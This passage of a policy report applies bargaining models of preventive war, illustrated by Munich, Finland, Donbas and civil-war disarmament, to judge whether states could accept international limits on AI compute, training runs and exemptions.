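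Other work also suggests that the size of the shift matters. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports fewer preventive wars in a laboratory bargaining game when the shift was smaller. Schub, in *Unfair Fights*, argues that the more unequal the two sides are at the start, the smaller the shift needed to undermine bargaining. Powell's test gives a similar result, though the threshold changes only slightly. With δ = 0.95 and a tenth of the prize at stake in a war, it takes a shift of about 14 points to break an agreement if A starts with odds of 0.5, and about 12 if it starts with 0.1.

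### Slow shifts that add up

Powell doubts that economic growth changes military odds quickly enough to cause war in this way, although he adds that choosing realistic numbers for such simple models is very hard. New technology might change the odds faster. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2011) model the spread of new military technologies and find that a state can start a war because it expects the balance of power to change.

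The speed of a power shift may matter less than this suggests, because Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist. He connects this result to power transition theory, which attributes major wars to one great power's long rise relative to another.

Powell's reasoning shows why, if it covers several periods instead of one. Suppose that A gives B the whole prize for n periods, the most it could possibly offer. After that, A still has to receive at least what it could get by fighting. The same algebra then gives

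δⁿ·p(after n periods) − p(now) > d/(1 − d)

Suppose that A's odds start at 0.3 and rise by 2 percentage points a year, that war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and that δ = 0.99. Over one year, the left side is about 0.017, far below the 0.111 needed for a breakdown. Over eight years it is about 0.124, so B prefers to fight even though no single year's change would be enough. At δ = 0.95, the left side never exceeds 0.01, because B discounts distant losses faster than they build up.

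An agreement can therefore fail even if every annual review finds only a small change in power. This is a particular danger for an agreement meant to protect a long reflection, because governments that care about the distant future are the ones that respond to slow shifts. Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after some delay. A declining state might receive generous terms for several years, then attack shortly before its advantage disappears. A few peaceful years are therefore weak evidence that the shift is harmless.

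### A test for signing

Powell's test shows when an agreement will fail even with the most generous promises from the rising side. A government deciding whether to sign needs a stricter test, because it can't count on generous treatment later. Neither Fearon nor Powell offers one, so from here on this report uses its own signing test, which simplifies their models and is not a published result.

Let k be the cost of having no deal, which for now is the same for both sides. It is a loss in every period, measured as a share of the prize. If B refuses to sign, it can expect 1 − p(now) − k per period. If it signs, A's odds rise to p(next), and B's fallback becomes 1 − p(next) − k. B also gets a share of the savings, which are the losses that both sides avoid by having a deal, 2k in total. If they split the savings evenly, B receives k and ends up with 1 − p(next). B therefore signs if

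p(next) − p(now) < k

In words, a side signs only if its fall in power is smaller than what no deal would cost it.

Suppose the odds are even and each side would lose 0.1 without a deal. B can expect 0.4 if it refuses. It will therefore sign a term that raises A's odds to 0.56, which leaves B with 0.44, but refuse one that raises them to 0.65, which leaves B with 0.35.

If A can take all the savings, B ends up with only its weaker fallback. Any fall in B's power then leaves it worse off than refusing, so it wants compensation in advance. For a fall of 0.06 and δ = 0.9, B loses 0.06 in every later period, which is worth 0.54 today. To sign, B would need 0.54 on top of the 0.4 it could expect anyway, or 94% of the first period's prize. If the fall were 0.07, even the whole first period's prize would not be enough.

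The limit changes if having no deal would cost one side more than the other. With an even split of the savings, B can accept a fall of up to the average of the two costs. If having no deal would cost A 0.3 and B only 0.1, B can accept a fall of up to 0.2. A's fear of an unrestrained race therefore makes B safer, as long as B gets half of the savings. If one side is more patient, the other may get less than half. Payments at signing can also raise the limit. With equal costs of 0.1, an even split and δ = 0.9, giving B the entire prize in the first period would let it accept a fall of almost 0.17 instead of 0.1.

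In a race, p(now) should be the odds B expects if it refuses to sign, not its odds today, and the fall should be measured from there. If B's odds are even today but it expects them to drop to 0.35 in an unrestrained race, a term that would leave them at 0.42 improves its position, although B is weaker than it is now. A term that looks unfair compared with today's balance of power can therefore pass the test. If one side expects to pull ahead in a race, a term that freezes today's balance can fail it.

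Each government applies the test to its own estimates, so two governments that disagree about the race can reach opposite conclusions about the same term. Outsiders may not know those estimates, and research on past wars has the same difficulty. According to *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, testing the theory requires measuring how much leaders expected power to shift, which is harder than measuring how it actually changed.

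The test treats each government as a single actor, which can make a term look more acceptable than it is. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins. Suppose that each state is equally likely to win a war, that war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and that whichever faction holds office must give the other a quarter of what the country has. The ruling faction's chance of staying in office is 0.5 under peace and 0.8 after a victory. The country as a whole would do better with any share above 0.45 than with war, but the ruling faction would accept no less than 0.585. The rival state will concede at most 0.55, so no deal is acceptable to both.

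## Checking the models against past cases and experiments

Governments seldom publish the estimates required for the signing test. But historians can study cases in which one state demanded something that would clearly add to its military strength, and see whether the other side gave in and what followed. Experimenters can set the odds themselves and observe what people do.

### The Sudetenland, 1938

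In September 1938 Germany demanded the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's mostly ethnic German border region. It covered about 29,000 square kilometres, a fifth of the country. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Annexation of the Sudetenland*, it contained all of the Czechoslovak army's defensive positions against Germany. By then the Czechs had finished about 10,000 light pillboxes and more than 250 heavy blockhouses along their borders. On 23 September they called up more than 1.1 million men, most of whom reported within hours. The Sudetenland also held a significant part of the country's heavy industry, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Hitler's Occupation of Czechoslovakia*.

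Giving up the Sudetenland would therefore deprive Czechoslovakia of its line of defence, much as losing a river line would. In Fearon's model, a state refuses a concession like that unless its chances in a war are already hopeless. Czechoslovakia's chances depended on its allies, and Britain and France had told its government that they would not fight for it if it refused. They settled the terms with Germany and Italy at Munich, with no Czechoslovak delegate in the talks, and President Edvard Beneš and his government accepted on 30 September. The outcome fits the model, but a refusal would also have fitted if France had promised to fight, so Munich is a weak test.

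German troops occupied the region in the first ten days of October. On 15 March 1939 they took the rest of the Czech lands, and the army, which had lost its fortifications, didn't resist. Hitler told the German parliament that the captured arms included 1,582 aircraft, 469 tanks, more than 2,000 guns and over a million rifles. Czech-built tanks made up more than a tenth of the tank force that invaded France the next year. Binar's study of the Czechoslovak army during the crisis describes a further harm that the models leave out. Many Czechs and Slovaks blame the decision to give in for the country's turn towards fascism that winter, and even for its acceptance of the Communist coup in 1948.

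Hitler had already ordered preparations to destroy Czechoslovakia in May 1938, so the concession at Munich made his second demand easier to enforce rather than creating it. Similarly, A in Fearon's model wants everything from the start, and only its means change.

It is harder to explain why Britain agreed, since it lost a possible ally with a million soldiers. Powell reads the 1930s partly as an information problem. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope that one of them would satisfy Germany, and they learned more about what Germany wanted from each response. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought that taking in the Sudeten Germans might be only a first step eastwards, but he didn't want to rush to conclusions. By August 1939 the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way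 of accommodating Hitler. Learning more made war more likely, which can't happen in a model where missing information is the only obstacle to a deal.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue instead that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected a war. They say these leaders believed that the balance had already tipped towards Germany by 1936 and that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade, so the leaders made concessions to delay the war until then. A related argument is that the Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, was short of money and allies and had a cheaper plan to build up airpower until Germany no longer dared to attack. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) replied to Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. *When states appease* (2014) explains Chamberlain's policy through domestic politics, arguing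 that he wanted to reduce the danger from Germany while his party and its voters wanted money spent at home.

If Ripsman and Levy are right, British leaders did roughly what the signing test requires, comparing the loss of Czechoslovakia with the odds they expected if they refused and had to fight at once. Britain gained radar stations and modern fighters during the extra year, while Germany gained the Czech arsenal, and historians still argue about which side benefited more.

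### The Soviet demands on Finland, 1939

Finland faced a similar demand a year later and refused it. In October 1939 the Soviet Union asked for a group of islands in the Gulf of Finland, part of a peninsula in the far north, and a strip of the Karelian Isthmus, the neck of land between Finland and Leningrad. It also wanted a thirty-year lease on a naval base at Hanko, near the mouth of the gulf, and the dismantling of the fortifications on the isthmus. Stalin said that he couldn't move Leningrad, which was then only about 32 kilometres from the border.

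The Soviet government calculated that Finland would cede 2,761 square kilometres and receive 5,529 in the forests of eastern Karelia. The exchange favoured Finland in area, and the land it would give up was only about 0.7% of its territory. But that land included part of the Karelian Isthmus, which was the main invasion route into the country and held its strongest defences, while the forests had little military value. A Soviet garrison at Hanko would also have stood behind any Finnish defensive line in the east.

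The Finns offered several of the smaller islands and a narrower strip near Leningrad but refused to lease Hanko. The talks ended in November, and the Soviet Union attacked on the 30th. After more than three months of fighting, in which roughly 25,000 Finns and at least 125,000 Soviet soldiers died, Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory. That was more than ten times the area the Soviet Union had first demanded.

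The experience of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania supports the fear that a Soviet base at Hanko would have led to further demands on Finland. In September and October 1939 the three countries let the Soviet Union station troops on their soil, and Lithuania received the city of Vilnius in exchange. The garrison in Estonia was larger than Estonia's peacetime army. In June 1940 Moscow demanded new governments and unlimited entry for its troops. None of the three could resist by then, and the Soviet Union annexed them all in August.

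The comparison is imperfect because the Baltic states were easier to invade than Finland and might have fallen even if they had refused the bases. There is also good evidence that the war began partly from misjudgement. Finland's foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought Stalin was bluffing, while Moscow expected a quick victory. Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, who commanded the Finnish army, and Juho Kusti Paasikivi, who led the delegation to Moscow, both wanted to concede more. Both were well informed, and they thought Finland would be safer if it accepted a good part of the Soviet demand.

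Historians also disagree about how much Stalin wanted. On the second day of the war he recognised a puppet government for Finland, which suggests that he meant to take the whole country. Yet he settled for less in March 1940 and again in 1944, at the end of a second war. That year Finland had to lease the Porkkala peninsula, within artillery range of Helsinki, to the Soviet Union for fifty years. The Soviet Union gave it back in 1956. If the relationship had been offense-dominant, such a base should have led step by step to the end of Finnish independence, but it didn't. Perhaps two wars had shown Moscow how much it would lose by demanding more.

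### The fortified part of Donetsk, as of early December 2026

Russia has been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine since February 2022. It demands that Ukraine withdraw from the land it still holds in Donbas, the industrial area made up of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. Almost all of this land is in Donetsk, since Russia controls about 99% of Luhansk, according to Deschide.md's *Manevra prin care Trump vrea să-i împace și pe Putin* (2026), a Moldovan news report. OBOZ.UA's *Что стоит за ультиматумом Путина о выходе ВСУ с Донбасса*, a Ukrainian military commentary, puts the area Ukraine still holds at about 4,950 square kilometres, while President Volodymyr Zelensky puts it at 6,000. Both figures are 1% of Ukraine or less.

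This 1% includes the cities of Sloviansk and Kramatorsk and the defensive line that Ukrainians call the belt of fortresses. If Ukraine withdrew, a later Russian attack would start west of that line, where Ukraine has fewer prepared defences. Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much this would shift the odds, but the demand, like the one on Finland, is for a small area that contains a large share of the defences.

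In October Vladimir Putin called the land "the territory of historical Russia" and said it was therefore inappropriate to talk of Ukrainian territorial losses, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). He has said Russia will take it by force if Ukraine doesn't leave. Earlier that month a source close to the Kremlin said Putin would return to peace talks only after getting the rest of Donbas, which he could present at home as a victory, according to h.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026).

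Kyiv says it would accept a ceasefire along the present front line at once, but won't withdraw voluntarily or recognise the occupied regions as Russian. Zelensky's argument is close to Fearon's. In a November speech summarised in fakti.bg's *Volodymyr Zelensky*, he said that even security guarantees would give no confidence that Russia would stop there, and named Kharkiv, Dnipro and Zaporizhzhia as possible next targets. He recalled that restraint over Crimea in 2014 hadn't prevented later occupations, and said that if the war resumed after a two-year pause, Ukraine might not be able to raise the same support at home or abroad. So in his view, both the pause and the loss of land would shift power.

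Some reports of Russia's aims support this fear. UA.News' *Putin demands new territorial concessions from Ukraine*, which relays the *Financial Times* through a Polish broadcaster, describes the transfer as a preliminary condition for a ceasefire, with more territorial demands to follow. According to fakti.bg's *Russia Calls for a New Security Architecture in Europe*, a Russian document reported by the *Washington Post* also calls for limits on Ukraine's army and an end to Western arms deliveries. Each of these terms would lower Ukraine's odds in a later war. Ukraine would have to judge them together, because it might be able to accept the loss of power from one but not from all three.

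The United States has tried several versions of the deal. In October NV's *U.S. demands Ukraine withdraw forces from Donbas, offers no concessions* (2026) cited a Ukrainian government source as saying that Washington wanted Ukraine to withdraw completely from Donbas and offered nothing in return. Days later Meduza, citing *The Economist*, described a plan for a demilitarized zone, with EU membership and investment for Ukraine if it gave up on joining NATO. In November Zelensky said that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would withdraw in return for NATO membership, and suggested that such a proposal could go to a public vote. The White House has not confirmed it. At the start of December there was still no ceasefire or treaty, and the guarantees on offer lacked agreed triggers and duties, as Berliner Zeitung's *Ukraine-Gespräche* (2026) reports.

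Much of the disagreement is about what happens without a deal. If Russia would soon take the rest of Donbas anyway, Ukraine would lose little by leaving and would save lives. If Russia can't take it without unbearable losses, a withdrawal would give Russia land it couldn't win by force. Deschide.md cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which counts more than 15 occasions when Putin had to postpone his deadline for capturing all of Donbas. Zelensky says Russia could lose another million troops capturing the rest, though he has a reason to give a high figure. Both governments are negotiating in public, and claiming that a concession would be fatal can also help a government get more in return for it.

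There are other explanations for Ukraine's refusal. Zelensky talks about homes and cities as well as defences, and UA.News' *Zelenskyy Rejects the Kremlin's Demands; There Will Be No Gift for Putin* quotes him rejecting legal recognition as a "gift". Ukraine's constitution also allows changes to its territory only through a national referendum. Attachment to the land can't be the whole explanation, because Kyiv is willing to stop fighting while Russia occupies about a fifth of the country, but refuses to hand over a further 1% that contains Ukraine's best fortifications. However, Zelensky distinguishes land that an army loses in battle from land that a government gives away, and a voter might care about that difference even if the land had no military use.

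### Laying down arms after a civil war

In civil wars, the dangerous term is often the restraint itself, rather than a concession of land as in the cases so far. A peace agreement usually requires the rebels to gather in camps, hand over their weapons and either go home or join a single national army, while the government keeps its police and most of its soldiers. Rebels who comply first may go from a fair chance in a fight to almost none within months. Everything they received in return, such as elections, cabinet seats or an amnesty, then depends on a government they can no longer threaten.

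Suppose the rebels' odds would fall from 0.3 to 0.05. If the savings are split evenly, then under the signing test the rebels should refuse unless each side would lose more than a quarter of the prize in every period without a deal. Few conflicts cause losses that large, and those that do have often ruined the country the parties are bargaining over.

Barbara Walter argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that this explains why so few civil wars end in negotiation. Between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states ended at the bargaining table, but only 20% of civil wars did. In the 41 civil wars she examined, negotiations always succeeded when an outside power promised to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did.

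This result is striking but rests on few cases, since only eight or so of the 41 wars ended in a lasting settlement. Outsiders might also offer guarantees only when peace is already likely, making the guarantees look more useful than they are. Page Fortna tested this possibility in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) and found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, and that even on cautious estimates their presence cuts the risk of renewed war by more than half. This supports Walter's claim that outsiders matter, although a peacekeeping mission often does much less than enforce a treaty.

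Other researchers have found that the terms matter too. Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, in *Stabilizing the Peace After Civil War* (2001), report that settlements lasted longer when third parties enforced them and when the terms gave threatened groups control over their own territory. Glassmyer and Sambanis, in *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination* (2008), studied deals that bring rebels into the national army, which should reassure the rebels because they keep their guns. They found that these deals had not been effective at building peace, which they attribute in many cases to poor implementation.

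Angola shows how hard it is to tell whether a party returns to war out of fear or ambition. Under a 1991 agreement, the government and the rebel movement UNITA were supposed to demobilise and form a joint army before an election, while a few hundred UN observers monitored them. Neither fully complied. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, came second in the presidential vote in September 1992, rejected the result and went back to war. He could argue that a disarmed UNITA would have been at the government's mercy. But he had also just lost an election he expected to win, and he still had an army because disarmament had failed.

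### Experiments and statistics

Experiments with students can vary the time horizon in a bargaining game, which historians can't do with a case like Munich. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested Fearon's simpler model, in which power shifts once, whatever the two sides agree. Player A offers player B a share of a prize worth 1. If B accepts, they divide it. If B refuses, each pays 0.2 and a lottery gives the whole prize to one of them, who collects 1 in every later period. A's chance of winning the lottery is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 from then on, and both players know this.

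After each period, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. The chance of continuing represents δ, and only this chance differed between two groups of 36 students. In one group it was 0.3, which makes fighting in the first period worth 0.8 to B and the best peaceful bargain about 1.07, so a deal is possible. The model predicts an offer of 0.73, which B accepts. In the other group it was 0.7, which makes fighting worth about 2.13 and the best peaceful bargain only 1.56, so B should refuse even the whole first prize.

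Each student played every other student in a session of 12, and then they played the series again. They earned a $10 fee plus a dollar per point from one of the two series. The table shows how often B refused in the second series.

| First-period offers to B | 0.3 chance of another period | 0.7 chance of another period |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% refused | 63% refused |
| Offers of 0.5 or more | 45% | 61% |
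| Offers of 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

The students refused more often when the future was longer, as the model predicts. The gap across all offers is 12 percentage points and could be chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The gap for generous offers is 26 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The overall gap is smaller because both groups almost always refused low offers.

The model is much worse at predicting how often people fight. In the group with the short future, B should accept an offer of 0.73 or more, but students refused about a third of the offers of 0.7 or more, and the average offer was only 0.63. In the group with the long future, B should always refuse, but students accepted about two in five offers of 0.7 or more. Some players may have cared about fairness, and others may not have looked ahead. The two groups refused almost equally often in the first series,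 54% and 55%, so the students seem to have learned the danger from experience.

Tingley also looked for signs of learning in a game theory class. Students who played the game after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse than those who played before it, but the confidence interval runs from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have made no difference. The main experiment had only six sessions, and the players in each session influenced each other. Tingley's statistics account for repeated choices by the same person but not for this influence, so the p-values are probably too small.

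Tingley mentions a working paper by McBride and Skaperdas (2009) that used a different model and also found that a longer future led to more conflict. Abbink and colleagues found that smaller shifts in power led to fewer preventive wars. Together, these results give reasonable support to both parts of the mechanism, the size of the shift and the weight of the future. The players were mostly students with a few dollars at stake. Officials have more experience, more advice and more to lose, and nobody knows whether this would make them behave more as the model predicts.

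In statistical studies of real wars, by contrast, the stakes are real but researchers can't observe the leaders' expectations. Tingley notes that earlier studies either ignored leaders' time horizons or struggled to measure them. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) estimates how large a shift in power states could have anticipated, and finds that war is more likely when that shift is larger. This is good evidence that leaders respond to the future as the theory predicts. But these estimates may differ from what leaders believed, and a government that fears a rival's rise may also have other quarrels with it that would lead to war anyway.

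### The concessions that left no record

If the models are right, many refusals of power-shifting terms leave no record. A government that foresees a term shifting power against it will often keep that term off the agenda. Its diplomats let a proposal drop in a private conversation, or the other side guesses the answer and never asks. A researcher who counts only wars and signed treaties will miss many of these refusals and can't say how often states turn down such terms.

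The best-known cases are also a skewed sample. Record argues in a US Army monograph that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since the Second World War more than the appeasement of Nazi Germany. Munich is famous because the concession ended in disaster. Israel had returned the whole of the Sinai, which had served it as a buffer, to Egypt by 1982, and the two countries have not fought since. Few people cite this as a lesson about concessions, although it is evidence against the idea that one concession always leads to another. Anyone who learned about bargaining from Munich alone would overestimate how often that happens.

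Another limit of this evidence is that the two sides couldn't change the shift in power by bargaining. In the laboratory games the experimenter fixed the shift in advance, and in Bell and Johnson's data it comes mostly from one country growing or arming faster than another. Powell wrote in 2006 that he knew of only two models in which the parties bargain over the source of their own future power. He shows that the same mechanism causes breakdowns in those models and in models where bargaining doesn't affect the shift, which is a reason to take the experiments seriously here. But his result doesn't show that real people would make small concessions and refuse large ones.

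An experiment could test this directly. The share that B gives up in one period would set A's odds of winning in the next, and A would choose how much to ask for. Some pairs could divide the prize into hundredths and others only into quarters. Fearon's model predicts that B will lose ground slowly in the first group and that bargaining will freeze or break down in the second. Tingley suggests a related experiment in which players bargain over the distribution of power itself, because Chadefaux has shown that this can remove the commitment problem in theory.

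## Judging limits on compute and training

Governments that negotiate a limit on compute would be bargaining over a source of their own future power, which Tingley's students couldn't do, because chips help determine who has the better AI in the next round. How much a limit shifts power depends on how strongly extra compute improves AI, and on how strongly better AI improves a state's chances in a conflict or a race. If either effect is weak, states can divide chips much as they divide other valuable goods.

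### How strongly compute feeds back into AI research

Extra compute lets a developer train larger models and run more copies of the AI systems that help with research for the next model. If the second effect is strong enough, a lead in compute can compound.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when progress would start to speed itself up. Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by less than 1%, growth slows unless developers keep adding people and chips. If it speeds up discovery by more than 1%, growth accelerates even when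 people and chips stay fixed.

They estimate that the loop would become self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score for AI models, made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains in AI engineers' productivity, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. That is below the threshold, but they find that the feedback has been getting stronger and don't rule out that it will become self-sustaining soon.

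Their estimate is rough. Companies say that AI writes a substantial part of their code, but code is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of technical advances that AI produces among the biggest unknowns, and they found no data on how much of the laboratories' research spending goes to running AI models. An error of six percentage points would be enough to reverse their conclusion.

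They also give reasons why the loop could stay weak. AI may lack the judgement to choose good research problems, which would leave human researchers as a bottleneck. Data or the compute needed for experiments might also be bottlenecks. AI may speed up only the parts of the work that are easy to check, and some of those have limited room for improvement. For example, code that runs at 50% efficiency can only double in speed. The evidence on whether extra research labour can replace experiments is inconclusive, which matters for a restraint agreement. A cap on chips also slows progress in software if research needs experiments, but software keeps improving under the cap if AI researchers can manage without many of them.

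Negotiators can't tell whether AI progress has become self-amplifying just by watching how fast AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its model, self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification.

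Software progress is already fast. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to bring a model to a given level in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, falls by a factor of three each year. Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole development process, and 2.5 times a year for pre-training at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would multiply what a fixed stock of chips can do by about 100 to 100,000. But progress this fast has always happened alongside rapid growth in compute, so it would probably slow down under a cap.

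A lead in software also doesn't last long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest actor would need a couple of years if both countries paused. Openly released models shorten the gap for everyone else. Scher and colleagues counted two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, among those near the frontier in late 2025.

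### What compounding does to a lead

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the feedback matters. Two states start with equally capable AI and split the world's compute 60:40. Each year, a state's AI capability is multiplied by 1 + 2 × its share of compute, which is 2.2 for the state with more compute and 1.8 for the other. After five years, their AIs are about 52 and 19 times as capable as at the start, a lead of 2.7 to 1. If each state instead gained a fixed amount each year, 1.2 times the starting level for the first and 0.8 times for the second, they would reach 7 and 5 times that level, a lead of 1.4 to 1.

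The multiplying version corresponds to a loop exactly at the threshold Cunningham and colleagues describe, and the adding version has no loop. Their estimate of 9% is three fifths of the 15% required to reach that threshold. A simple way to model a loop of that strength is to make each year's gain proportional to capability raised to the power 0.6.

| Strength of the feedback | Lead after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
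|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gains only add up) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 (gains multiply) | 2.7 | 7.4 | No limit |

If the loop's strength is below 1, the lead settles at the compute ratio, here 1.5, raised to the power 1/(1 − strength). So even a loop too weak to sustain itself can increase a lead from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate of Cunningham and colleagues is only partly reassuring for the state with fewer chips, because the lead would stop growing but might stop at a level that state can't accept. The calculation leaves out copying and espionage, which would narrow the lead.

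### How far better AI turns into power

In the smooth version of Fearon's power function, the exponent a sets how decisive an advantage in resources is. Nobody has measured this exponent for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects arguments that point to very different values.

Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent, so a modest lead in AI could be decisive and *a* would be high. Fearon argues that countermeasures would work even against superintelligence. Other writers expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Sceptics add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect. If these objections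 are right, *a* is well below 1, at least between nuclear-armed states.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments looking at the same proposal may therefore use different exponents. An accurate count of chips would not resolve that disagreement.

### An equal cap

An equal cap gives each side the same amount of compute. Suppose the leader holds 70% of the compute and the follower 30%, and these shares would stay the same without a deal. Without a deal, the leader's odds are 0.60 if a is 0.5, 0.70 if a is 1, and 0.84 if a is 2. An equal cap lowers them to 0.50, a fall of 0.10, 0.20 or 0.34 respectively.

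If each side would lose 0.15 of the prize in every period without a deal, and they split the savings evenly, the leader passes the signing test only when the fall is less than 0.15. The leader therefore signs only when a is 0.5. The fall also depends on the share the leader expects without a deal.

| Leader's expected share without a deal | Fall if a = 0.5 | Fall if a = 1 | Fall if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
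| 60% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

A leader that expects to pull ahead in a race rejects an equal cap at every exponent in the table, but a leader that expects to lose ground might accept the cap even if a is 1.

The result is also sensitive to the 0.15 figure. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop. Suppose a race carries this risk and a deal would remove it. If governments cared only about their shares of the prize, the expected loss would be 0.07 for the leader and 0.03 for the follower, and the average of 0.05 would be too small to make any cap in the table acceptable. If each government also valued survival as much as the whole prize, the average loss would be 0.15. If each valued survival five times as much, it would be 0.55, and the leader would accept every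 cap in the table. Scher and colleagues are right if governments believe the 10% figure and value survival far above winning.

An equal cap on chips also lets the leader keep its software advantage. If the leader is six months ahead entirely because of better software, its chips are 1.7 times as productive if software improves threefold a year, and 3.2 times if it improves tenfold. With equal numbers of chips, the leader then has 63% or 76% of the effective compute. With a at 1, its odds fall by 0.17 or 0.12 rather than 0.20, and the smaller fall passes the test. This makes the cap easier for the leader to sign and less valuable to the follower, until the follower catches up in software and the leader loses the rest of its advantage.

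### Proportional cuts and freezes

If both sides cut their compute by the same fraction, their shares don't change. A test based only on shares would pass any proportional cut, however deep. Compounding changes the result, because capability grows with the amount of compute as well as the share.

With the same 70:30 split, equally capable AI at the start and gains that multiply, the two sides' capabilities grow by factors of 2.4 and 1.6 a year without a deal. After five years, the leader is 7.6 times as capable as the other side. If both cut their compute by 90%, the factors fall to 1.14 and 1.06, and the leader is only 1.4 times as capable after five years. With a at 1, its odds are then 0.59 instead of 0.88. That loss of 0.29 compared with the race is nearly twice what it could accept, even though the term looks neutral. If gains added instead of multiplying, the loss would be 0.10 and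 the leader could sign.

If a country needs a minimum amount of compute for its hospitals, banks and cyber defences, deep cuts also bring the follower to that minimum first. After a 90% cut, hidden chips count for ten times as much relative to declared ones, which favours whichever side can hide them better.

A freeze keeps each side's compute at its level on a fixed date, which helps the side that expected to lose ground and hurts the side that expected to gain. Both sides may expect to gain. If a is 1 and the leader expects its share to rise from 70% to 80%, a freeze leaves it 0.10 worse off than it expected to be. If the follower expects to catch up fully, the same freeze leaves it 0.20 worse off, and it refuses. These forecasts can't both be right, but each government acts on its own forecast.

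The date a freeze takes effect matters a great deal. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the parties announced a freeze a year in advance, and the leader tripled its stock during that year while the follower doubled its own, a 70:30 split of chips between them would become 78:22. A freeze on the number of chips would also let each side replace old chips with faster ones.

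A freeze can pass the signing test and still fail later. If gains multiply, a follower held at 30% of the compute falls behind just as fast as it would in a race with the same split, so it has no reason to refuse the freeze. But five years later the leader is 7.6 times ahead and can demand new terms. A compute freeze preserves the balance of power only if software stops improving or both sides improve it equally.

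### Limits on the size of a training run

A training threshold, which some proposals call a compute cap, limits how much compute a developer may use to train one model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. The idea resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. That treaty limited the size of each test but did not limit the number of tests.

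Scher and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Their reference chip, Nvidia's H100, performs almost 10¹⁵ of them per second. At full speed, a state with 100,000 of these chips could finish a run at the threshold in under three hours and about 3,000 runs in a year, while a state with 10,000 could finish about 300. The first state could therefore try ten times as many ideas, even though the same limit applies to each run.

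Most research compute doesn't go into final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on them in 2024 and the rest on experiments, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. A threshold on training runs with no limit on total compute therefore stops the largest models but leaves most of the advantage of owning more chips. This makes a threshold easier for the leader to sign than an equal cap. The follower gains less from a threshold than from a cap, but it no longer has to match the leader's biggest runs.

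A new algorithm can also change the balance suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress. If one side secretly made a discovery that large, it could train a much better model without crossing the threshold, and its odds would jump as an army's do when it gains the far bank of a river.

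### Exemptions

Most proposals let people keep using the AI they already have. Otherwise, governments would have to switch off systems that businesses and hospitals rely on. But exempting existing models strengthens whoever has the best ones when the agreement takes effect.

Suppose that one side has a model trained with 100 times the permitted compute, which the agreement exempts, and its rival does not. The rival could match it only by improving its algorithms. This would take a little over four years if their efficiency tripled each year, and two years if it rose tenfold each year. If the agreement also restricts research on algorithms, the rival might never catch up, even though the exemption and the research limit each seem harmless separately. Together, these terms also encourage each side to finish its largest training run just before signing.

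The exemption is more dangerous after human-level AI, because the exempt models can then do AI research themselves. A side with 70% of the chips could run 70% of the world's automated researchers without training anything new. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, an agreement must also control inference (the running of finished models), and that this would require more invasive measures.

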